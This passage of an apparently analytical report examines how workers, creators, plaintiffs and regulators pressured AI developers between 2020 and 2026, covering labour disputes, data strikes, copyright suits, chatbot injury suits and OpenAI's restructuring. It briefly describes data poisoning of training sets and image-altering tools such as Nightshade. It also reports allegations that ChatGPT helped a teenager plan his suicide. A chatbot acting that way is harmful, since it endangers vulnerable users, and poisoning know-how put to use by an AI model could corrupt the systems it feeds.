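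Both cases have moved slowly since. The labour court was due to rule on them on 12 February 2026 but postponed the rulings that day, which delayed any trial (allAfrica, *Kenya*, 2026). Another 30 former moderators have sued Meta and Sama for 3.6 billion shillings, or about $28 million (Muthoni, *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*). In November campaigners were still calling for compensation (Ngugi, *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health*, 2026). By contrast, Facebook agreed in 2020 to pay $52 million to moderators in the United States who said the work had damaged their mental health.

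The Kenyan government has an interest in the outcome too. In December 2024, President William Ruto promised outsourcing companies a change in the law to protect them from such lawsuits. Gathimba (2026) argues in *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* that the government has in effect taken Meta's side because it wants outsourcing jobs. It has some reason to fear losing them. By April 2025, The Guardian reported, Majorel was moderating for Meta from Ghana, where base pay was about £64 a month. Even with the highest bonuses, moderators there earned less than Sama had paid in Nairobi.

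### The smart glasses contract

Sama kept other work for Meta, including labelling video from Meta's camera glasses to train its AI models. In February 2026 workers told two Swedish newspapers that they had to watch people undressing, using the toilet and having sex. Kenya's data protection office confirmed on 31 March that it was investigating. Meta ended the contract less than two months after the first articles, and on 16 April Sama told 1,108 employees that they would lose their jobs. They had six days' notice, according to WeeTracker's *Kenyan Data Workers Who Flagged Meta Smart Glasses Sex Videos Fired* (2026).

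Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026) reported that Sama had tried to keep the work. Meta and Sama disagree about whether the workers' complaints had anything to do with the cancellation (Vallance, *Meta and subcontractor dispute layoffs of Kenyan workers*). The timing makes a link plausible, though Meta may have worried more about press coverage or the regulator than about the workers. If the complaints did cause the cancellation, they backfired, because the workers lost their income and Meta could have the same kind of footage labelled elsewhere.

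### Raters in the United States

This also happens outside low-wage countries. Google pays contractors to employ raters, who judge the quality of search results and AI answers. Raters at one contractor, Appen, campaigned with the Alphabet Workers Union and in January 2023 won a pay rise from as little as $10 an hour to at least $14. This was a level 1 concession, made through the contractor. A year later Google announced that it was dropping Appen, which had earned about $83 million from Google in 2023, 30% of its revenue. The pay rise depended on that contract, though there is no good evidence that the campaign caused Google to end it.

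Many raters at GlobalLogic, another Google contractor, had master's degrees or doctorates. They earned between $18 and $32 an hour for improving the answers of Google's Gemini models. Wired reported in September 2025 that GlobalLogic had laid off more than 200 of the raters the month before, during a dispute over pay and conditions. Some complained to the National Labor Relations Board, the federal labour regulator, that they had lost their jobs for speaking up. Google responded that the raters worked for GlobalLogic or its subcontractors.

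Workers who labelled data for other developers through Scale AI and Surge AI have sued the two companies in California, saying that they were underpaid and should have been classified as employees. A labelling company can leave a country quickly, as Scale AI did in March 2024 when it shut Kenyan workers out of its Remotasks platform with almost no notice.

### The Hollywood strikes

The Writers Guild of America (WGA) went on strike on 2 May 2023, and the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, followed on 14 July. Both unions were bargaining with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which negotiates for the major studios and streaming services. Pay from streaming was the largest issue, but both also wanted limits on AI. A year later SAG-AFTRA's video game performers also went on strike, and AI was the main obstacle to a deal, according to PC Gamer's *The videogame voice actors'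 strike officially ends*.

| Contract | Strike | Main AI terms |
|---|---|---|
| Writers, 2023 | 148 days | AI does not count as a writer; studios must disclose AI material they give to writers and cannot make writers use AI |
| Actors, 2023 | 118 days | Consent for digital replicas; notice and bargaining before a studio uses a wholly artificial performer |
| Video games, 2025 | 320 days | Consent, disclosure and minimum pay for replicas; performers can suspend consent to new AI material during a strike |
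| Writers, 2026 | None | Keeps the 2023 terms; studios must tell the union if they license scripts for AI training |
| Actors, 2026 | None | Stricter limits on replicas and artificial performers; the same duty to report training licences |

The writers' AI terms protect pay and credit more than they restrict the technology. A studio cannot hand a writer an AI-generated script and pay the lower fee for a rewrite, according to Written By, the guild's magazine. There is good evidence that the strike produced these terms. Before it began, the studios had rejected the guild's AI proposal and offered annual meetings about new technology instead. But the contract did not forbid studios to train AI on writers' scripts. The guild reserved the right to argue that such training was already illegal, according to LAist.

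In 2026 both unions settled without a strike. The writers took less than a month (Ulaby, 2026, *Hollywood studios reach a tentative agreement with writers union*) and put most of their effort into rescuing their health fund. Screen Daily reported that 4,738 of them voted on the deal, compared with about 9,000 in 2023. The lower turnout may just reflect a quieter year, but the industry had also shrunk, and people short of work are in a poor position to strike.

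The actors' 2026 deal went further on AI. Studios now say they do not intend to give a human role to an artificial performer unless it adds "significant additional value". If a studio breaks the rules, the union can seek damages larger than the wage an actor would have earned, according to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026). Insiders told TheWrap that the "additional value" test is subjective (*SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections*), so its effect will depend largely on the first arbitrations.

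### Whom the contracts bind

These are contracts between unions and the companies that hire their members. The list of companies the AMPTP signed for in the writers' agreement includes Amazon Studios and Apple Development, but not OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta (WGA, 2026). The video game agreement likewise covers companies such as Activision, Electronic Arts and Disney (Frankfurt Kurnit).

The rule on training licences comes closest to affecting AI developers directly, but its wording leaves large gaps. A studio must notify the guild when it sells a licence to a "non-affiliated third party" to train a commercial AI system that is open to the public. On a plain reading, Amazon Studios could pass scripts to Amazon's own AI developers without notifying the guild. The rule also doesn't cover tools that studios train for internal use, or developers that copy scripts without asking. Even where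 the rule applies, the guild gets only a notice and a meeting. It cannot veto the licence, and writers are not guaranteed a share of the money.

Two AI companies have nevertheless reached agreements with actors. Replica Studios, which sold artificial voices to game makers, signed a contract with SAG-AFTRA in January 2024. It needed actors' voices, which the union could withhold. In autumn 2025, users of OpenAI's video generator Sora 2 made clips of the actor Bryan Cranston without his consent. Cranston went to the union, and on 20 October OpenAI issued a joint statement with Cranston, the union and several talent agencies, saying that it had strengthened its safeguards against such copies. This was a level 3 concession by a frontier developer, and the complaint very probably helped to cause it. But OpenAI had no contract with the union to break, so the pressure came from bad publicity and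 the risk of lawsuits.

### Weeks against months

Substitution explains most of the difference between the two groups. Sama's workers were bargaining with a company that Meta could replace, so in the formula from the first section, s (the avoidable share of the loss) was close to 1 for Meta. Meta could move moderation from Sama to Majorel in about three months, and it ended the smart glasses contract within two months.

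The studios could not hire other experienced screenwriters, because the guild's contract covered almost all of the American industry. Writers who worked through the strike also risked exclusion from the guild, and so from most future jobs. The studios still had finished films, reality shows and foreign series to release, so s was well above zero, which helps explain why they held out for months.

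Video games fall somewhere in between. Some companies recast roles with performers willing to work, and SAG-AFTRA let work continue on many games already in production. The union took 320 days to win, much longer than in film and television, even though the makers of 80 games had accepted its AI terms during the strike (SAG-AFTRA).

Other explanations deserve some weight. Hollywood's unions are rich and famous, and American law protects strikes. Kenyan moderators also had the disadvantage of suing one company while another paid their wages. But the GlobalLogic raters, who were highly educated and worked in the United States, did little better than the workers in Nairobi. The raters lacked a contract that would still apply if Google changed supplier.

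AI could weaken the writers and actors in the same way, by supplying replacements. A studio that owns a good replica of an actor can keep filming while the actor is on strike. The 2026 actors' contract therefore bars studios from using a replica during a strike if its use requires the actor's consent and the actor could refuse to work. This may prove the most valuable of the AI clauses because it protects the unions' ability to win others in future.

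### What it would take to bind a developer

Labellers need companies to have obligations that still apply when the work moves elsewhere. A final ruling in Kenya that Meta was the real employer would help, but only for work done in Kenya, and Meta could respond by sending even less work there. Laws that make companies check their suppliers for abuses can cover work in other countries too. Johnston (2025), in *Human Rights in the AI Supply Chain*, finds that some of these laws already apply to AI companies, but many cover physical goods rather than services, and the United States has no comprehensive law of this kind.

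The clothing industry offers another model, though it took a disaster to get brands to adopt it. In 2013 the Rana Plaza factory building in Bangladesh collapsed, killing more than 1,100 people. Over 200 brands then signed an agreement with unions that made the brands answerable for safety in their suppliers' factories, with binding arbitration. A similar agreement for data work would have to include most large developers and cover every country they use, or the work would move to wherever the agreement did not apply.

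Writers and actors are closer to binding AI developers, because the actors' 2026 contract already contains a clause that could apply to one. If a studio transfers an actor's digital replica to another company, the studio stays responsible for how that company uses it, unless the union approves the new owner's finances and the new owner promises in writing to follow the contract's replica rules, including arbitration. An AI developer that bought replicas could therefore be bound by those rules.

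The unions could ask for the same condition on training licences when the contracts expire in 2030. Studios would resist because it would make their libraries harder to sell. The condition would bind developers only if [copyright law](#) required them to buy a licence, since a developer that could get the material without one would have no reason to sign.

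## Withholding training data and suing over it, 2020–2026

Most people whose text, pictures and music AI developers train on have no contract with those developers, so they cannot strike as writers and actors can against a studio that needs their next script or performance. They can instead try to keep their work out of training sets or sue over copies that developers have already made. Withholding work has so far made little measurable difference to models, while one lawsuit cost Anthropic $1.5 billion.

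### Strikes, poisoning and helping a rival

The idea that the public could use its data to pressure developers is older than ChatGPT. *Data Leverage* (Vincent, Li and colleagues, 2020) described three ways to do it. In a data strike, people withhold or delete their data. In data poisoning, they supply misleading data so that the system learns the wrong things. In conscious data contribution, they give their data to a competitor they prefer.

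Each tactic has a drawback. Strikers get worse service, because the system no longer has data on what they like. Poisoning needs fewer people than a strike, since altering 3% of the training data or less can noticeably change how some systems behave. But it may be illegal, and if the company finds and deletes the false data, the poisoning has achieved no more than a strike would. Helping a competitor is only useful if there is a competitor worth helping.

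The researcher Ali Alkhatib said in MIT Technology Review's *How to poison the data that Big Tech uses to surveil you* (2021) that "collective action is really hard", especially among people who use a search engine for five seconds and never think of themselves as a group. Alkhatib also wondered whether poisoning would mostly make more work for the people who moderate and label companies' data.

### Why a strike needs so many people

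The first simulations of data strikes used a film recommender trained on a million ratings from about 6,000 people. With all the data, it found 77.4% of the films that users liked. When 30% of users withheld their ratings but kept using the service, the figure fell only to 76.7%. When 30% left altogether, it fell to 53.9%, because the service could no longer recommend anything to them.

The 0.7 points lost to the strike were half of what personal recommendations added, since a system that showed everyone the same ranking would still have found 76.0%. But the strikers bore much of that loss. With 20 million ratings, users who had not joined a 30% strike lost just 4.2% of the benefit of personal recommendations. They lost about a quarter of it only when 77% of users joined. At Netflix, a 30% strike would have meant about 55 million subscribers, according to Quartz.

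Returns diminish because most of what a system learns from one person's data it can also learn from someone else's. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind estimated the effect for language models in 2022. In simplified form, for a model of fixed size:

error = E + B ÷ n^0.28

Here n is the amount of training text, B is a constant, and E is the error that would remain however much text the developer added. Losing 8% of the text raises the second term by about 2.4%, and losing half raises it by 21%. To double it, campaigners would have to remove about 92% of the text. (This treats all text as equally useful. A strike by the best sources would do more harm than one by average sources.)

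The same curve helps a small competitor, which starts with so little data that each contribution counts for a lot. Vincent and Hecht (2021), in *Can “Conscious Data Contribution” Help Users to Exert “Data Leverage”*, simulated this with two recommenders, an image classifier and a filter for abusive comments. They measured how much of the gap the competitor closed:

gap closed = (competitor's score − baseline) ÷ (large company's score − baseline)

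If the baseline is 50, the large company scores 90 and the competitor scores 82, the competitor has closed 80% of the gap. In the simulations, data from 5% of users closed half the gap, and data from 20% closed at least 80% in all four tasks. When 30% of users also deleted their data from the large company, the gap closed by at most another five percentage points.

These were small systems, and the tactic suits services that learn from clicks and ratings. It is less useful against a language model developer, whose competitors can collect the same public web pages without anyone's help.

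### How much of the web closed

Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to ask particular crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, to stay away. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) examined 14,000 web domains behind three widely used collections of training text. In mid-2023, about 1% of the text came from sites that fully blocked at least one important AI crawler. By April 2024, the share was 5–7% overall and 20–33% among the largest sites, and nearly 45% of the text from large news sites was off limits.

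Website owners restricted some companies more than others. In one of the collections, the largest sites restricted OpenAI's crawlers for 25.9% of the text, Anthropic's for 13.3% and Meta's for 4.1%. They restricted Google's search crawler for only 1.0%, presumably because they needed visitors from Google.

Most smaller sites have never objected. In October 2026, Lawenda checked 3.4 million Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German sites for *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026) and found an opt-out from AI training on 45,837, or 1.3%. The true share is probably higher, because the lists of sites came from Common Crawl, a free web archive, and left out sites that block its crawler. In a random sample of Slovak sites, 4.3% had an opt-out.

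Software vendors' default settings, rather than site owners' choices, produced 78% of the Czech opt-outs and 71% of the Slovak ones. Between 60% and 95% of a vendor's sites had the opt-out when the vendor switched it on by default, compared with at most 2.1% when owners had to switch it on themselves. A default therefore avoids the problem that worried Alkhatib, because one company can withhold the data of thousands of sites at once.

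But robots.txt is only a request. In *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) tracked 130 self-declared bots at their university for 40 days. Bots were less likely to obey stricter rules, and AI search crawlers rarely checked the file. One university's logs may not represent the whole web, but a site owner who wants to keep crawlers out needs something stronger than robots.txt.

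### Cloudflare's blocks and prices

Cloudflare, an American company that handles traffic for a large share of the world's websites, can refuse to deliver their pages to a crawler. On 1 July 2025 Cloudflare (2025) announced that it would block AI crawlers "by default", though in practice it asked new customers whether to block them. It also began a private trial of a payment system. A site sets a price for each visit, and the crawler accepts the price in its request for the page (Cloudflare, *Introducing Pay Per Crawl (private beta)*, 2025).

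Cloudflare adopted stricter defaults on 15 September 2026. It now blocks training crawlers and AI agents on pages with advertising unless the site owner allows them. According to Constantin (2026), in *Cloudflare gives AI crawlers a September deadline to pay up*, this applies to new sites and to free customers who have never changed their settings. Search crawlers are still allowed, but a crawler that combines search with training is blocked unless its operator lets sites refuse one and allow the other. This could stop companies from using search traffic to get training data.

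Two weeks later, Cloudflare's *Pay Per Use* (2026) introduced a scheme in which AI companies report when they use publishers' content, and Cloudflare bills them and pays the publishers. The scheme depends on the AI companies reporting accurately. One partner, the search company Ceramic.ai, pays publishers when their content appears in its results, according to PPC Land. It is much easier to charge for a page that appears in an answer than for one page among billions in a training set.

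Cloudflare profits from selling this control, and the new defaults are too recent to judge. They also can't recover anything that developers collected earlier.

### Tools for artists

Artists can also alter images that crawlers are likely to collect anyway. Glaze and Nightshade, two free tools from the University of Chicago, change a picture in ways that people barely notice but that mislead a model about the picture's style or subject. People have downloaded them millions of times. Other researchers have since published methods for detecting or removing such changes, so artists face the arms race that Vincent and colleagues expected. There is no public evidence that these tools have damaged a major developer's model or forced a developer to pay.

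### What developers can use instead

In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) tested how much a developer loses by respecting opt-outs. They trained one small language model on a large web collection and another on the same collection without the sites that had opted out by January 2025, which made the collection 8% smaller. On ten tests of general knowledge, the first model averaged 42.5% and the second 42.8%. When the researchers also removed 1,158 news publishers, the average was 42.6%.

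One reason is that blocked text is still available on other sites. The share of documents containing a long passage matching text on The New York Times' website fell only from 0.354% to 0.267%, largely because other sites had republished the articles. Medicine was an exception, where models did worse without the major publishers' text.

The experiment may understate the loss for frontier developers. Both models were trained on 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words), so the opt-outs changed the mix of text but not the amount. A company that already uses all the good text it can find may be unable to replace what it loses. Its models are also far larger and can retain more of the facts that appear on only a few sites, so they may lose more when those sites opt out.

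Developers can license some of the data they lose access to. OpenAI's 2024 agreement with News Corp, which publishes The Wall Street Journal, was reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years, and Google reportedly pays the discussion site Reddit $60 million a year. Such deals often also cover new material and the right to show it in answers, so they don't show how much developers pay for training data alone.

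Developers can also train on synthetic data, which is text generated by a model. Microsoft reported that synthetic data made up 40% of the training mix for Phi-4, a small model released in December 2024. Synthetic data works well for mathematics and programming exercises, but it can't supply recent news or the results of a new medical trial.

So s in the formula from the first section is close to 1 for most general text. It is lower for specialised and recent material, which is mostly what developers pay for.

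### Fair use and Bartz v. Anthropic

A lawsuit over past copying is harder to avoid, because a developer can't find a substitute for a book it has already copied. Its main defence in the United States is fair use, which allows some copying without permission. Courts weigh four factors:

- the purpose of the use, including whether it is "transformative", meaning that it does something new with the work;
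- the nature of the work;
- how much of it the user copied;
- the effect on the market for the original.

Developers argue that training is transformative because a model learns patterns from books and does not republish them. Rights holders reply that developers copy whole works to sell products that compete with those works.

In August 2024 the thriller writer Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic, which had downloaded more than seven million copies of books from pirate websites. Anthropic had also bought printed books, cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and thrown the paper away. On 23 June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training on books was fair use, and so was scanning books that Anthropic had bought. But he ruled that keeping a permanent library of pirated books was not fair use, even if Anthropic later trained on some of them.

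In July Alsup allowed the authors to represent other copyright holders whose books had been pirated. American law lets a court award at least $750 for each work without proof of financial loss, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. For the 482,460 books on the final list, that meant at least $362 million and in theory as much as $72 billion. A 2% chance of the maximum amounted to an expected loss of about $1.4 billion. Anthropic told an appeals court that it was under enormous pressure to settle. In September, about three months before the trial was due, it agreed to pay $1.5 billion. The lawsuit almost certainly caused this level 1 concession.

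The settlement comes to about $3,000 a book, before lawyers' fees and any split between author and publisher. By the time Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave final approval on 20 July 2026, authors or publishers had filed claims for 91% of the books, according to Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). TechSpot's *Anthropic's landmark $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors wins final court approval* (2026) reports that she rejected objections that the payout was too small and the lawyers' share too large. The first payments, about 70% of each award, were scheduled for the week of 23 November, according to the Anthropic Copyright Settlement website.

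Anthropic also had to destroy the pirated files and its copies of them, apart from any it was legally required to keep. It did not have to delete or retrain a model, or license books in future. The settlement covers only what Anthropic did up to 25 August 2025 and excludes Claude's answers, so authors can still sue if Claude reproduces their books. There was no payment for many of the seven million files, because some were duplicates and others were copies of books whose copyright nobody had registered in time.

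Alsup's finding that training is fair use also survived. Because Anthropic settled, no appeals court reviewed it, and other judges are free to disagree.

### From 99 days of revenue to eight

Anthropic's revenue grew so fast that the settlement soon equaled a much smaller share of it. The revenue figures come from a securities filing that Fortune reported on in November 2026.

| | July–September 2025 | July–September 2026 |
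|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's revenue | $1.4 billion | $17 billion |
| Settlement as a share of it | 107% | 9% |
| Days of revenue needed to pay it | 99 | 8 |

The settlement fell from 27% of Anthropic's annualised revenue (quarterly revenue times four) to about 2%. Anthropic could pay in instalments over two years, so nearly a third of the money was not due until its revenue had grown about twelvefold. A company growing this fast has a good reason to settle now and pay later, although revenue is not the same as spare cash.

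### Meta, OpenAI and the question of market dilution

Two days after Alsup's ruling, another San Francisco judge, Vince Chhabria, ruled in *Kadrey v. Meta*. Thirteen authors, including Richard Kadrey and Sarah Silverman, had sued Meta for training its Llama models on pirated books. Chhabria ruled for Meta on training, but mainly because the authors had offered so little evidence of harm to their sales. He left open a separate claim that Meta had shared pirated books while downloading them.

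Chhabria thought that training without permission would be illegal in many other cases because of market dilution. A model that can write endless romances or biographies might reduce sales of existing ones without copying a sentence from any of them. Alsup had dismissed this worry by comparing training to teaching schoolchildren to write, but Chhabria replied that a schoolchild cannot flood the market with competing books.

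The disagreement matters more than the two results because, if higher courts accept market dilution, developers may need licences even for books they bought. Copyright normally protects authors against copying but not against competition, which favours Alsup's view. But fair use law explicitly requires courts to consider the market for the original, and here the competing product exists only because the developer copied the originals.

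*The New York Times v. OpenAI*, filed in December 2023 and now joined with similar cases, may help settle the matter. The Times argues that OpenAI and Microsoft copied its articles for training and that ChatGPT sometimes reproduced them. Both companies have asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. According to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026), publishers were asserting rights in 10.8 million works and still waiting for a decision in early November. Several of the 20 supporting briefs OpenAI cited attacked the market dilution theory.

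The US government sided with the developers, telling the court that training on copyrighted text should not expose them to broad liability, according to Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*. The publishers responded that OpenAI and Microsoft wanted to copy entire articles freely, Law360's *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's Fair Use Arguments* reports.

At $3,000 each, 10.8 million works would cost OpenAI $32.4 billion, or $8.1 billion at the usual legal minimum of $750. The actual total could be lower, because American law counts a compilation as one work, and OpenAI could argue that a whole issue of a newspaper is a compilation. Still, the potential cost is a reason OpenAI might fight for years, while Anthropic, which had fewer works at stake and an adverse ruling on piracy, chose to settle.

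### The record labels get new models

The three largest record companies, Universal, Sony and Warner, sued the song generators Suno and Udio in June 2024. Universal settled with Udio in October 2025, and Warner settled with both companies the next month. Udio stopped letting users download songs and agreed to build a new service on licensed music. Suno promised to introduce licensed models in 2026 and retire the old ones. Universal and Sony did not join Warner's settlement with Suno.

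These are the clearest cases of a copyright suit changing what developers train on. They combine payment with a change of process (levels 1 and 2 on the concession scale), and the promise to retire existing models goes further than anything Anthropic accepted. The labels had an advantage because they own most of the world's popular recordings, which a song generator can't easily replace but can license in a few deals. A developer of language models would have to deal with hundreds of thousands of authors, and it can do without almost any one of them.

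### Europe's courts disagree too

EU law allows companies to mine text and data they can lawfully access, unless the owner has opted out in machine-readable form. Courts in Germany and Britain, which has its own rules, have reached different conclusions about training and what a trained model contains.

| Case | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| *GEMA v. OpenAI*, Munich, November 2025 | OpenAI infringed copyright in nine songs | Its models had memorised the lyrics and could reproduce them |
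| *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, London, November 2025 | Getty lost its main remaining copyright claim | The image model did not store copies of Getty's pictures |
| *Kneschke v. LAION*, Hamburg appeal court, December 2025 | A photographer lost to the maker of a training dataset | The photographer had not shown that machines could read the opt-out in 2021 |

OpenAI said it would appeal against the Munich ruling. A developer can comply with the ruling relatively easily, by stopping its model from reproducing lyrics rather than removing every song from the training data. In London, Getty had dropped its claim about the training itself because it could not show that the training had taken place in Britain. Developers can therefore avoid some national copyright laws by training elsewhere, which is another example of displacement.

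The form of the opt-out mattered in the Hamburg case because the photographer's agency had forbidden automated copying in terms of use written in ordinary English. Almost all opt-outs in Lawenda's survey used machine-readable signals, so the defence that an opt-out was not machine-readable should work less often for newer datasets.

### A price for piracy, not yet for training

The book cases did more to discourage piracy than to change training, and Anthropic had begun to move away from piracy before Bartz sued it. In February 2024, six months before the suit, Anthropic hired a former head of partnerships for Google's book-scanning project to obtain books on a large scale, and it went on to buy and scan millions of them. Authors had already sued OpenAI and Meta in 2023, so Anthropic may still have been reacting to those lawsuits.

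Under Alsup's ruling, a developer can avoid the $3,000 by buying a used copy. If buying and scanning a book cost $20 (an invented figure), all 482,460 would have cost about $9.6 million, less than 1% of the settlement. Authors receive nothing when a used copy is sold, but they can earn money from a licence. In 2024 the publisher HarperCollins offered authors half of a $5,000 fee per book for a three-year training licence, reportedly for Microsoft. If courts reject the market dilution argument, developers will have little reason to buy such licences for books they can get second-hand, though they may still pay for new or restricted material.

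No frontier developer is known to have delayed a model because of a copyright case, so the suits have not produced a level 5 concession. (The injury suits over chatbots, which came later, asked for different things.)

If developers have to pay for training data, the largest will find it easiest to afford. At $3,000 each, 100,000 books would cost $300 million. That is less than two days of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, but far more than most university projects could afford. Blocking crawlers also affects researchers and non-profits, as Longpre and colleagues warned, because many rely on Common Crawl and cannot negotiate with thousands of publishers.

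A smaller developer can still do without the disputed material. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes a Swiss public project that trained open models with up to 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model learns. The project respected AI opt-outs even for pages collected before their owners had objected. Fan's results suggest that this does little harm to such models' general knowledge but more to their knowledge of fields like medicine, where the project would have to pay for a licence or leave the best sources to richer competitors.

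## Lawsuits over harm and over the right to proceed, 2024–2026

Authors and publishers sued AI developers for copying. Others used the law to get safer chatbots, to influence OpenAI's restructuring, or to stop the development of more powerful models. The chatbot safeguards came soonest and cost the companies least. By early December 2026, no court was known to have ordered a developer to stop building a model.

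### Two teenagers and two complaints

Character.AI is a service where people chat with bots that play fictional characters, celebrities or friends. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, talked for months to a bot modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character, and killed himself in February 2024. On 22 October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google, saying they had released a dangerous product to children without adequate safeguards. Google had recently rehired the founders and reportedly paid $2.7 billion in a deal to license the company's technology.

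Character.AI answered that the First Amendment protected its bot's output. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway declined to accept this at that early stage and let most of the claims go ahead, including product liability claims about the app's design. Being able to pursue the product liability claims helped Garcia because courts often hold manufacturers liable for defective designs but rarely hold authors liable for what readers do. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas. The parties did not disclose the terms, and no jury or appeals court tested Conway's reasoning.

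Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, killed himself in April 2025 after confiding in ChatGPT for months. His parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 26 August. They alleged that ChatGPT had discouraged their son from turning to his family and had helped him plan his death, and that OpenAI had rushed the model to market. In November OpenAI denied responsibility. It told the court that Raine had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had directed him to sources of help more than 100 times. By then OpenAI had changed ChatGPT, though no court had ruled on the claims.

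Other families also sued OpenAI. In October 2026 the legal advocacy group Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

### Which pressure changed the products?

The dates help to separate the lawsuits from the other pressures on the two companies.

| Date | Pressure | Product change |
|---|---|---|
| 22 October 2024 | Garcia sues | Character.AI announces suicide-prevention messages, a notice after an hour's use and stricter settings for minors |
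| December 2024 | Two Texas families sue; Texas opens an investigation | Character.AI announces a separate model for teenagers and promises parental controls |
| March 2025 | Suits continue | Character.AI offers parents weekly activity reports |
| 26 August 2025 | The Raines sue | OpenAI promises parental controls |
| September 2025 | Federal regulators question seven companies; Garcia and Matthew Raine testify in the Senate | OpenAI announces age prediction on 16 September and launches parental controls on 29 September |
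| October 2025 | California passes a chatbot law; senators propose banning companion bots for minors | Character.AI says on 29 October that it will close open-ended chat to minors by 25 November |
| January 2026 | Character.AI and Google settle | OpenAI starts to roll out age prediction |

Character.AI must have started building its first safeguards before Garcia sued. It may have expected the suit, and it had probably been answering questions from The New York Times, which published a long article about Setzer's death the day after she filed. The lawsuit and the press coverage came too close together to separate their effects.

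OpenAI's response to the Raines' lawsuit is easier to interpret. On the day they sued, it published a post about its plans. The post said OpenAI had meant to share more after its next major model update, but recent cases had persuaded it to do so sooner. It released parental controls about five weeks later. OpenAI may have wanted them anyway, but the lawsuit and the coverage of it very probably led it to release them sooner.

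Age prediction, which tries to identify minors from how they use ChatGPT, had more to do with pressure from Congress and federal regulators. OpenAI announced it on the morning of the Senate hearing, five days after the Federal Trade Commission demanded information from OpenAI, Character.AI and five other companies.

Character.AI took its largest step just over a year after Garcia sued, 16 days after California's governor signed the chatbot law, and one day after senators introduced their bill. The California law required warnings and suicide protocols, but only the Senate bill would have kept minors out. Character.AI itself cited recent news reports and questions from regulators. The threat of legislation therefore looks like a stronger immediate cause than the lawsuits. But the suits contributed indirectly, because the parents who had sued were also the lawmakers' most persuasive witnesses.

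Meta offers a rough comparison. In August 2025 Reuters revealed that Meta's internal guidelines had allowed its chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with children. The company announced parental controls for its AI characters that October and suspended teenagers' access to them in January 2026. An embarrassing news report and pressure from politicians can evidently produce similar changes without a lawsuit over a death.

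Most of these were level 3 concessions. Closing chat to minors was technically level 4, since it changed who could use the system, but Character.AI said under-18s made up less than 10% of its users. The company was also no longer trying to be a frontier developer. The safeguards also have gaps. OpenAI's parental controls work only if a parent and child link their accounts, and a teenager turned away by Character.AI can lie about their age or try another companion app.

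### What became of Character.AI

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Investors had valued it at $1 billion in 2023. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that the company had more than $50 million in debt, which it blamed on high development costs. Legal fees, settlements and the loss of younger users must have hurt its finances, but there is no good evidence that they caused the bankruptcy.

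Character.AI's service is likely to survive. A company called Smirks and Pangs won the auction for the app, brand and models with a bid of more than $32 million, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (Character.AI, 2026). The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business* (2026) reports that $24.7 million of the bid was cash and that there were 21 million user accounts, which makes the whole bid worth about $1.50 an account. Disney agreed to pay another $20 million for certain legal claims and a licence to some of Character.AI's intellectual property.

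The attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia used the sale of Character.ai to make further demands, setting nine conditions for handling users' data. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, found none of these conditions in the 48-page contract form for bidders. The company has since said that the buyer will not receive the accounts or data of under-18s. The court had yet to approve the sale; a hearing was due on 7 and 8 December.

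Suing a small company may not stop its product, because the company can file for bankruptcy. The filing normally freezes lawsuits against it, and a buyer can often take over the business without taking on the old claims. The buyer can then keep running the bots without ever having faced the families in court.

### The consent OpenAI needed

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit. From 2019 it raised money through a subsidiary that the non-profit controlled and that capped investors' profits. In December 2024 it proposed to turn the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a company that must balance its shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. The non-profit would have received shares but lost control.

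A charity's assets have to serve its charitable purpose, and state attorneys general enforce that rule. OpenAI was incorporated in Delaware and based in California. It did not need a permit from either state's attorney general, Kathy Jennings in Delaware or Rob Bonta in California, but either could sue to block its restructuring, so in practice it needed both to say they would not object. Delay could also be expensive, because the Japanese investor SoftBank could cut a planned $40 billion investment to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of 2025.

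Outsiders had no rights over OpenAI's structure, but they could give the two attorneys general arguments and make approval politically awkward. Public Citizen, a consumer group, and a coalition of California charities campaigned to protect the non-profit's assets. In April 2025 former OpenAI employees, law professors and Nobel laureates published an open letter, *Not For Private Gain*, which asked Jennings and Bonta to keep the non-profit in charge. On 5 May OpenAI dropped its plan to end the non-profit's control. It said it had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to both attorneys general.

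Jennings and Bonta let the restructuring go ahead on 28 October 2025. By then OpenAI had agreed to the following:

- The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On safety and security, the directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' returns.
- The foundation's safety committee can stop the release of a model, and its chairman may observe the company's board but not sit on it.
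- OpenAI stays in California, gives the officials notice of major changes and keeps working to reduce risks to teenagers.

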